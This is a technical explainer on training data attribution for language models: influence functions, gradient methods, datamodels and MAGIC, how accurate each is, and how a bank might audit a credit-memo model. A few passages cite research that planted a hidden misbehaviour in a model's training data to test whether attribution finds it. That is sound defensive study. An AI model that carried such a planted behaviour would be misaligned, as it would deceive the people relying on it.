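At the lowest point of any smooth function the gradient is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

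This has to stay true as $\varepsilon$ changes. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla^2_\theta L(z_i, \theta^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a square table with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter moves, so the table as a whole describes how the loss curves around $\theta^*$. Solving for the rate of change gives

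$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*).$$

Multiplying by the inverse $H^{-1}$ amounts to dividing by the curvature, so the parameters move much less in directions where the loss rises steeply on both sides than in directions where it is nearly flat.

Removal means $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the parameters change by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$. The last step converts this into a change in the output:

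$$\Delta_z \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*).$$

The symbol $\top$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. An example gets a high score if training on it pushes the parameters in directions that affect the output. The approximation is to treat the rate of change at $\varepsilon = 0$ as constant all the way to $-1/n$.

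### A regression small enough to check

A least-squares fit of the line $y = \theta x$ to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6) has a slope of 23/14, or about 1.643, which is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$. The first two points lie on the line $y = x$, so removing (3,6) lowers the slope to 5/5, or 1.

With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient at (3,6) is $x(\theta x - y) = 3 \times (4.929 - 6) = -3.214$. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, or 14/3. The influence function therefore predicts a change in slope of $\frac{1}{3} \times (-3.214) \div 4.667 = -0.230$, which would lower the slope to 1.413. The true change is $-0.643$, nearly three times as large.

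The error arises because the Hessian still includes the point being removed. The point (3,6) supplies nine of the 14 units of curvature. Removing it leaves five, so the slope moves 14/5 times as far as the formula predicts. For (1,1), which supplies one unit, the formula predicts a change of 0.046, and the actual change is 0.049. Influence functions therefore underestimate the effect of removing influential points, and the error is largest for the most influential ones. The formula still ranks the three points correctly, which is enough for a validator who only wants to know which files to read first.

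If (3,6) is included twice, the slope rises to 41/23, or 1.783. Removing one copy lowers it by 0.140, and removing both lowers it by 0.783. Adding the two individual effects gives 0.280, about a third of the combined effect. The sum is too small because the remaining copy keeps the slope high when the other is removed. Approximation error plays no part, since 0.140 is the exact leave-one-out effect. With fifty copies, removing one would lower the slope by 0.0002, while removing all fifty would lower it by 0.989.

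A bank's old credit memos contain many near-copies. If five hundred of them describe seasonal workers in the same dismissive phrase, each may score close to zero even though together they account for the model's behaviour. Quirke and colleagues state that the methods in their software library assume the effect of removing a group of examples roughly equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a method called TRAK on language models that had learned invented facts. It recovered about 90% of the relevant documents when one document stated each fact, but under 10% when fifty did, although the researchers attribute much of the drop to averaging scores over irrelevant words.

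### Why language models break the assumptions

The regression meets the conditions that the derivation needs. Its loss has one lowest point, the fit reaches it, and the loss curves upward on either side. Language models meet none of these conditions. Developers stop training before the loss bottoms out, partly to save computing. The models have so many parameters that many different settings fit the data about equally well. The formula divides by the curvature of the loss, which in some directions is zero or even negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is then undefined.

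The usual repair is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative, and to add a small positive number $\lambda$, called damping, to each diagonal entry. This ensures that the inverse $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ always exists, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

The repaired formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining without an example. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) broke down the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining on several kinds of network. Much of it arises because retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained model. Damping widens the gap by holding the parameters close to their trained values. Because the model had not finished learning, retraining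 also improves it in ways unrelated to the missing example. These differences contributed far more to the gap than the errors from the straight-line approximation and from solving the equations imprecisely.

The repaired formula does closely approximate the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the finished model would shift if training put less weight on $z$ while keeping the model's parameters and its other predictions near their present values. Bae and colleagues argue that this is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples, and in one respect better than retraining, because it leaves out the effect of extra training, which is only a nuisance. Grosse and colleagues are more cautious about large models, where they expect the method to miss cases in which an example helped reorganise the network during training. A validator can therefore defend reading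 a score as an estimate of how the model would shift if training put slightly less weight on the manual, but not as evidence that the model would never have learned something without it.

Training in stages causes another difficulty. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the formula does not account for when the model saw an example. Applying it to pretraining and fine-tuning data together requires assuming that the final parameters are optimal for both, but fine-tuning often makes a model forget some of what it learned earlier.

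### Methods that work from the finished model

The Hessian of a model with one billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody computes it. Practical methods differ mostly in what they use instead.

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature. One training step on $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and this changes the loss on the query $q$ by about $-\eta\, \nabla_\theta L(q, \theta)^{\top} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$. If the two gradients point the same way, training on $z$ makes the query more likely. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. The version that takes the least compute uses only the final model and needs one gradient per training example.

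TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, adds corrections so that the comparison works on a whole pretraining corpus. It scores an example by multiplying its corrected gradient with that of the query:

$$\text{score}(z, q) = \bar{G}(z) \cdot \bar{G}(q), \qquad \bar{G}(z) = \frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z) \rVert}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)}{\sqrt{V}}.$$

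$V$ holds the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, and dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating. $P$ is a random projection that compresses billions of numbers into 65,536 while roughly preserving the products between gradients. $R$ is a rough approximation of the Hessian, computed from the compressed gradients. Chang and colleagues found that the top results still tended to be texts that only shared the query's template, so they mixed gradients from the queries into $R$ to reduce the effect of whatever the queries have in common. The last step scales every gradient to length one, because otherwise a few examples with unusually large gradients would rank highly for every query. This scaling means that a TrackStar score can only rank examples, not estimate how much the output would change.

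TrackStar has been run on a model with 8 billion parameters and its full pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens, split into 365 million examples. At 65,536 numbers per example, the stored gradients total about 24 trillion numbers. Storing them takes a lot of disk space, but the developer computes them only once and can reuse them for any later query.

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) stays closer to the real curvature. It treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its output. The layer's curvature then factors into two small tables, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones together have about 34 million. The independence assumption is false, and EK-FAC partly corrects for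 it by re-estimating the strength of the curvature in each direction. Fitting the K-FAC tables takes one pass over the training data, and the EK-FAC correction takes another.

With EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues moved influence functions from networks of 300 million parameters to a language model with 52 billion. They had to limit the work to one type of layer and to pretrained models before any fine-tuning. They could also search only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed texts more influential than those they reported. Software has improved since, and in *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four high-end graphics processors (GPUs). However, those were speed tests on 512 short sequences, or about 260,000 tokens, and OLMo's training data is some 18 million times larger.

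Berdoz and colleagues reverse the procedure. They train the model a little towards the output and, separately, a little away from it, then look for the training examples whose loss differs most between the two versions. This avoids comparing the output with a separate gradient for every training example, but it requires a fresh pass over the data for each output. The score is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether an example encouraged or discouraged the output, which a validator would want to know.

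### Retraining on random subsets

Datamodels follow the definition more literally. The researcher trains many models, each on a random subset of the data, and records each model's output. A simple regression then predicts the output based on which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its score.

A datamodel can solve the problem of duplicates because some of the random subsets it is fitted to contain no copies. The leave-one-out test removes only one copy at a time, so it never measures the effect of removing both. Suppose the regression with two copies of (3,6) always keeps the other points and includes each copy on a separate coin flip. The slope is 1.000 with neither copy, 1.643 with one and 1.783 with both. A datamodel fitted to these outcomes gives each copy a score of 0.391, and the two scores add up to 0.783, the true joint effect. With five hundred near-identical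 memos, though, a random half of the data would almost never exclude them all, so the researcher would have to include or drop them as a group.

The main drawback is the amount of compute required. The Shapley value, a related measure that averages an example's contribution over every possible subset, would take $2^n$ training runs for $n$ examples, or more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Datamodels use only a sample of subsets, but Chang and colleagues still rule them out for pretraining, because even one pretraining run takes so much compute. A bank fine-tuning a small model on its own files, however, may be able to do a few hundred short runs.

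### Methods that follow the training run

A finished model doesn't record the order of its training data. Unrolling methods account for that order by working backwards through the training steps, so they don't need the model to have reached a minimum of the loss, and they can treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate stages. A naive implementation has to store the parameters from every step.

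SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. This gives a formula much like the influence function, applied segment by segment. In their experiments, six checkpoints were enough.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, gives each training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and treats the output as a function of all these weights. It computes the exact gradient of that function without simplifying the training run. Researchers call this gradient a metagradient because it passes through the whole of training. MAGIC starts from the output and moves back one training step at a time, calculating how much the weights of the examples in that step contributed, and adds up the contributions. Saving every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the software saves a few and recomputes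 the rest.

A metagradient is computed for one query, and the same list of numbers predicts the effect of deleting any subset of the data (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). But the prediction is still linear. MAGIC would also give 1.413 for the three-point regression, because it computes the exact slope at full weight and extends it in a straight line. Ilyas and Engstrom find the same pattern in language models, where predictions are nearly perfect for removing a random 1% of the data and get worse as the share grows.

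MAGIC also needs smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the gradient only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Developers can often adjust them, or start the attribution after a few hundred training steps, though the second option leaves the examples in those early steps without a score. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the results depends on the training recipe. A developer who wants this kind of evidence therefore has to plan for it before training starts.

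### What each method needs

| Method | Model access | Data access | Checkpoints | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace (matching only) | Output text | Full training text, indexed | None | About 4.5 seconds per response, plus 40 TB of fast storage |
| Gradient similarity | Weights | Every example to be scored | Final one; several for TracIn | One gradient per example |
| TrackStar | Weights | Every example to be scored | Final one | A fitting pass, plus 65,536 stored numbers per example |
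| K-FAC, EK-FAC | Weights | Every example to be scored | Final one | One or two fitting passes, plus a gradient per example |
| Datamodels | Ability to retrain | Full training set | None | Often hundreds of training runs or more |
| SOURCE | Weights | Full training set | A few, such as six | A curvature fit at each checkpoint |
| MAGIC | Ability to replay training | Full training set, in order | States from throughout the run | 3–5 times the cost of training, per query |

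Which method is fastest depends on how many outputs the validator wants to explain. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU to explain a single output of a small image classifier, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's running time grows with each additional output, while that of the other two stays roughly the same.

For most banks, access to the model and its training data is the tighter limit. The developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release the final weights without the pretraining checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues note that SOURCE and MAGIC then work only on fine-tuning, where the user's own run produces the checkpoints. A bank that fine-tunes such a model on 20,000 of its credit memos could use MAGIC to estimate which memos led it to call seasonal workers unreliable. Tracing fifty disputed outputs would take as much compute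 as 150 to 250 fine-tuning runs. If the behavior came from pretraining, the bank couldn't trace it. A bank that rents a model through an interface has neither the weights nor the training data, so it can't run any of these methods itself, including OLMoTrace.

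## How accurate attribution is on language models

Suppose a bank runs an attribution method on its 20,000 credit memos, and memo 4,112 ranks as the most influential on the model's description of seasonal workers. Researchers test such results in two main ways. They retrain the model on less data and compare the result with what the scores predicted, or they check whether training text they already know to be relevant ranks near the top.

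### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score is the usual measure for the first kind of test. It is the rank correlation between the outputs attribution predicts for models retrained on random subsets of the data and their actual outputs. To compute it, Ilyas and Engstrom draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, each omitting the same share of the examples. They train a model on each subset and measure its loss on the query, $f(S_j)$. The attribution method has to predict that loss without retraining, which it usually does by adding up the scores of the omitted examples:

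$$\hat f(S_j) = f(\theta^*) + \sum_{z \notin S_j} \hat\Delta_z,$$

where $\hat\Delta_z$ is the estimated leave-one-out effect of $z$. The score is 1 if the predictions put the retrained models in the right order, about 0 if they are unrelated to the real order, and −1 if they reverse it.

A method can score 1 and still get the size of an effect badly wrong. In the three-point regression from the previous section, the influence function predicts that removing the first, second or third point will give a slope of 1.689, 1.827 or 1.413, respectively. The real slopes are 1.692, 1.900 and 1.000. The predictions are in the right order, so the score is 1, but the last prediction is too high by 0.413.

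Tests on random subsets are also a weak check on the score of any particular example. If each subset omits 1% of 20,000 memos, any given memo is missing from about one subset in a hundred, and its score could be far off without lowering the overall result much. The tests also rarely measure the effect of removing every copy of a duplicated memo, since a random 1% almost never includes them all.

A more direct test is to remove the highest-ranked training passages and retrain the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes both this test and the linear datamodeling score. For the score, the researchers reuse results from 100 retrainings of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each on a random half of a set of Wikipedia articles. For the direct test, they remove the 50 to 300 highest-ranked passages, retrain, and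 compare the loss on the query passages with the loss after removing random passages.

Researchers use substitutes when retraining would take too much compute. Berdoz and colleagues take one extra training step on the highest-ranked examples and measure how much more likely the query becomes. They checked this shortcut against retraining from scratch. However, it measures the effect of training on the examples once more. That effect could be large even if deleting the examples would change nothing because other documents contain the same information.

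### Results for methods that follow the training run

MAGIC, the method that works backwards through every training step, has the best scores. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on three collections of instructions and answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added parameters. They then left out random sets of 1% of the examples and tested how well MAGIC, TRAK and EK-FAC predicted the resulting loss on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.97, while the other two did no better than guessing. MAGIC also scored close to 1 on a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters when the removals were small. Its predictions were about the right size, while the other two methods' predictions were wrong by orders of magnitude.

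These figures come from replaying one fixed training run, so they describe one model. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that researchers often confuse this setting with retraining on reshuffled data. TRAK and EK-FAC are usually judged on new training runs, so part of MAGIC's lead comes from the choice of test.

Other methods that follow the training run are less accurate, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied why in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They compared the methods' estimates with a narrow ground truth. To obtain it, they removed one example from the only training step that used it, replayed everything else, and measured the change in loss.

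The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing formulas were derived for plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its current gradient. But developers nearly always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. When Deng and colleagues rewrote the formula for AdamW, the rank correlation for GPT-2 rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate (the size of the training steps).

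Most of the remaining error came from treating each training step as linear. This error accumulates from the step where an example appears to the end of training, so scores are more reliable for examples seen late in training than for those seen early. It also grows with the learning rate. On Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters fine-tuned on instructions, the corrected formula reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest, which was twelve times larger. Deng and colleagues also estimated the error for each example without retraining, and their estimates correlated with the real error at 0.83 to 0.89. They validated this method only on small image classifiers, but a similar one for language models would let a validator see which scores to distrust.

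### How retraining randomness blurs the target

Chance differences between training runs limit how well anyone can predict the effect of deleting an example. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The error in predicting a retrained model's results has two parts, the error in predicting the average retrained model and the variation between runs, which no attribution method can remove. If chance accounts for half of the variance among the retrained models, even a perfect prediction of the averages correlates with the individual results at only about $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. Unless researchers average several runs for each subset, a middling linear datamodeling score may reflect a noisy test as well as a poor method.

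Attribution scores are hardest to check for single examples, because their effects are small. Suppose removing a memo changes the model's output by a tenth of the standard deviation between training runs. By the usual sample-size formula, a researcher would need about 1,600 runs with the memo and 1,600 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the effect were as large as the standard deviation, 16 of each would be enough. For most single memos in a collection of 20,000, checking whether the score is right for newly trained models would take more runs than anyone could pay for.

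*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores are inconsistent across runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), researchers planted a hidden misbehaviour in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B and tried to find the planted examples by comparing the model's activations. On average, 35% of the examples in the top-ranked 5% were planted, but the spread across three seeds was also 35 percentage points. A validator who ran the method once could have concluded that it worked well or that it didn't work at all.

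Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose accepting the randomness in training and estimating how an example changes the range of models that training could produce. In a small curve-fitting problem, they found a data point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree much more. A method that predicts only the average would give this point a low score. They also show mathematically that, given long enough training, influence functions approximate the methods that follow the training run, without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. This is some reason to expect influence functions to work on neural networks, though the retraining experiments used small models and no language data.

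### Retrieval tests

Retrieval tests avoid most retraining. Researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts, ask it about one of them, and check whether attribution ranks the documents that taught that fact above the rest. Yu and colleagues first taught the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B about imaginary functions that always return the same value. EK-FAC found 70% of the relevant documents when each fact had one document, but only 45% when each had fifty. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question drove TRAK's recall, the share of relevant documents it found, to nearly zero. On a second task, which taught made-up rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method found more than 32% of the relevant documents. The keyword formula BM25 did well throughout because the invented names appeared in both the question and the relevant documents.

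Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$. They compared it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the two gradients are related by

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

Once the model has learned a fact and predicts the key word with 99% confidence, the usual gradient for that word is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The words from which the model learned the fact then add almost nothing to the document's score, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further. Using the log-odds gradient and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

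They then tested the change of loss by retraining on an outside set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the log-odds. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. So some of the poor results for attribution come from fixable choices. But there is no obvious way to choose the number of tokens when nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the sorting rules needed more than ten tokens.

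Success can also depend on how the question is worded. *DataDignity* (2026) reports on a scoring model trained to match outputs with source documents. On four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the scoring model's top-ten recall was 76–78% for plain queries and 14–22% for indirect ones.

A retrieval test can't show whether a document affected the output, because researchers decide which documents count as relevant and the model may have relied on others. A method can score lower for finding text that did affect the output, or higher for finding text whose removal would change nothing.

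### A controlled test on grammar and facts

Sindlinger and colleagues combined retraining with retrieval in a study from November 2026. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence they could find with that property from the training data. They trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data. If only the first model learned the pattern, it must have done so mostly from the removed sentences, and influence functions should rank those sentences highly.

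The GPT-2-type models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar tests used sentence pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. For three of the four patterns, filtering lowered the larger models' accuracy to roughly chance or below. For negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. The fourth pattern covered sentences such as "There are few cars", where "few" is allowed but "all" is not. Filtering hardly affected the larger models there, perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

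Sindlinger and colleagues then ran gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on 5 million training sentences and ranked the sentences by the difference between their scores for the correct and the incorrect test sentence. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences shared the pattern in "There are few cars". The highest share was 51% for negative polarity items and for questions such as "Which girls ran?", and 30% for "himself" and "herself". BM25 scored 100% on "himself" and "herself" by looking for the same pronoun.

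Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. A model may learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee", which also matches a pronoun to "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues mention concurrent work by Dai and others on smaller models, in which removing influential sentences that a pattern filter had missed reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The 30% precision therefore partly reflects how the researchers defined the pattern. But a validator would still have to read the list and guess why each sentence is there.

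Facts were harder. The researchers tested only facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten training sentences, then deleted all such sentences and other mentions of the rarer names. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of general text and by 3.2 points for one trained on Wikipedia. But the models had been right on only about a fifth of the facts to begin with, so the first model lost about a fifth of its original accuracy.

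The general-text model's net loss of 3.7 points after filtering is about 22 of the 601 facts. The filtered model missed 52 facts that the full model got right, so it must also have gained roughly 30 that the full model had missed. Filtering could cause some of these gains by removing wrong answers. For example, a model might pick Prague as the Czech capital more easily if Warsaw were no longer a possible answer. The two models also saw their data in different orders, and with one seed nobody can tell how many of the 52 losses were due to chance.

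For facts that only the full model had learned, at most 35% of the top ten sentences supported the fact. In the Wikipedia model, K-FAC mostly found sentences with only one of the two names. About a fifth of its results, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," had no finite verb. The researchers blame scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a short fragment.

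K-FAC was the most consistent method and gradient similarity the weakest. The study's main limits are that it used small models, one type of network and one seed. Larger models may rely on more abstract similarities, as Grosse and colleagues found, but size doesn't clearly improve the attribution of facts. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a test by Ruis and others on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where EK-FAC ranked supporting documents in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

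Another problem for validators is that the best rankings required a matched pair of sentences and knowledge of which was correct. With the correct sentence alone, the rankings for pronouns and negative polarity items no longer reliably picked out the pattern. A validator reviewing a credit memo has no official correct version and would have to write one.

### Whether different methods agree

If several methods identified the same memos, that would be some evidence for the result even without retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods: four that use gradients, including an influence function; three that use the model's internal activity; two that use separate models to turn text into lists of numbers reflecting its meaning; and three that use word overlap. The researchers fine-tuned seven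 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and tracing facts. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents.

Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little, and the rank correlation between gradient methods and methods based on meaning was negligible. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed more, though often only moderately. The same grouping appeared across models and tasks, so it probably isn't an accident of one experiment. Schoenegger and Roth read some of the top results and found that BM25 often matched documents with the same prompt template. Gradient methods tended to match documents with a similar structure or type of answer, and sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements about the model's knowledge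 cutoff.

Schoenegger and Roth also ran a less strict test. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a simple model to predict, from one method's scores, which document in a pair another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. When the methods were of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only between those based on word overlap and those based on meaning. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods' agreement on which of two documents ranks higher explains why earlier studies found that different methods did about equally well in practical tasks.

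This test would count two methods as perfectly predictable even if they ranked all documents in opposite orders, because the fitted model can give the first method's scores a negative weight. That may help explain why simple gradient similarity and the influence function predicted each other's choices well in the study even though their average rank correlation was close to zero. This could happen if they ranked documents similarly for some queries and in nearly reversed order for others.

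Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain without the top-ranked documents, so their results don't show which method is right. But low agreement means a result from one kind of method can't substitute for a result from another.

Even a single method gives different rankings depending on how the researcher measures the behaviour. In the experiment with planted misbehaviour on Llama-3.1-8B, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* compares several such measures for gradient similarity. With the loss on the whole response, a planted example outranked a clean one 45% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. With the margin between the possible answers, it did so 73% of the time. A bank that used the loss on its whole memo to explain one disputed word could make the same mistake.

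### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence scores help to change a model. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied one behaviour, declining to answer questions with no known answer. They used EK-FAC to pick the 2.5% of training examples predicted to most encourage the behaviour and the 2.5% predicted to most discourage it. They then retrained the models with each set either deleted or doubled in weight, keeping the data in the same order.

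Neither change worked reliably. The effects were unstable, no better than those of changing random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Stronger weights didn't help. The same thing happened with refusals of harmful requests on a 7-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, a test of such refusals, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered the score to 0.825, and so did deleting those that supposedly discouraged it. Deleting random examples lowered it slightly more, to 0.806.

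Rewriting the same examples had a much larger effect. Luo and colleagues kept each question and replaced its answer with one that showed the opposite behaviour. Rewriting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal cut the HarmBench score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples. The attribution scores had therefore identified examples where new text would have an unusually large effect. But rewriting doesn't test the influence formula's prediction, which is about the effect of giving the original text more or less weight.

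A bank could use such a list to decide which memos to correct before the next round of fine-tuning, but it couldn't cite the list as evidence that the original memos had caused the behaviour.

### Groups of data and fine-tuning

A defender of attribution could accept most of this but reply that validators rarely need a score for a single example. On this view, they want to know whether a group of data, such as the memos from one branch, is responsible, and they mainly care about fine-tuning, where the dataset is small. Groups do have larger effects than single examples, so their effects are easier to distinguish from the variation between runs. MAGIC's near-perfect results are also for groups, since each prediction covers a random 1% of the data.

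An investigation, however, examines groups of similar documents rather than random ones, and the individual scores of similar documents don't add up to their joint effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and others used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

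Coalson and others did much better with smaller units. They corrected the scores for words that appear in both toxic and harmless text, then discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with little harm to fluency. Attribution can therefore guide a successful change to a group of data if the researcher chooses the right unit. Matlin and colleagues note that nobody has shown that attribution beats a low-compute classifier for toxic words once the compute needed to calculate the scores is included.

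Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tested attribution in fine-tuning directly. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 documents, using LoRA. They looked for the documents responsible for seven behaviours, including bold formatting, a politically liberal lean, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used EK-FAC, two methods based on activations, and a language model that read and graded every document. For each method, they removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of documents, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing documents at random.

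For nearly every behaviour, removing the selected documents worked no better than removing random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did nothing to stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Fine-tuning on programming problems alone brought out most of the behaviours too. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already learned these behaviours as part of a general assistant personality that almost any fine-tuning brings out.

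Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Filtering reduced refusals, and adding the selected documents to the programming data brought them back. Luo and colleagues had no such success deleting examples, but they removed only 2.5% of the data and chose it with EK-FAC. Rosser and Lee, by contrast, had the most success with the grader and a probe (a simple classifier of activations).

The methods also worked when the bad data had a clear source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on the risky advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each method then chose 6,000 documents to remove.

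| How they chose the documents | Share of risky documents removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as grader | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC, the only influence function in the table, barely beat random removal, while having a language model read the documents worked as well as using the true labels. The activation method removed slightly fewer risky documents than EK-FAC but halved the rate of harmful answers, so that rate depends on more than the number of risky documents removed.

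The defence therefore holds for a narrow behaviour with a distinct source in the fine-tuning data, though even then influence functions may not be the best tool. It fails for behaviours the model learned in earlier training. A bank can partly check where a behaviour came from by running the same loan files through the version of the model from before fine-tuning. If that version also describes seasonal workers as unreliable, removing memos is unlikely to help. If it doesn't, and the bank suspects the memos from one branch, it can retrain without them a few times and measure the effect directly. Attribution would help mainly when the bank doesn't know which group of memos to suspect.

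### The largest models and datasets checked by retraining

The largest model on which researchers have checked attribution by retraining appears to be Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* fine-tuned it on data with a planted misbehaviour, then removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained with the same seed. Experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Rosser and Lee used models with 7 billion parameters and also covered only fine-tuning. MAGIC's score of 0.97 comes from a model about a quarter the size of Qwen3-8B.

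For pretraining, the largest dataset appears to be the 5.6 billion tokens that Sindlinger and colleagues used, with models of a few hundred million parameters. They retrained after removing text with a chosen property, rather than the text that the influence functions ranked highest. Coalson and others did remove the highest-ranked documents, but from a dataset of 1 billion tokens. The OLMo training data that OLMoTrace searches is about 800 times larger than Sindlinger and colleagues' dataset and 4,600 times larger than Coalson and others'.

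## What mechanistic tools show about a model's reasoning

Attribution scores are hard to check because testing them directly means retraining the model. Mechanistic tools work on the finished model, so a researcher can often test a result by changing something inside the model and seeing how the output changes. These tools require the model's weights but not its training data, so a bank that rents a model through an interface can't use them.

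A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that later layers use. Researchers use mechanistic tools to study what information those numbers carry and which of it affects the output.

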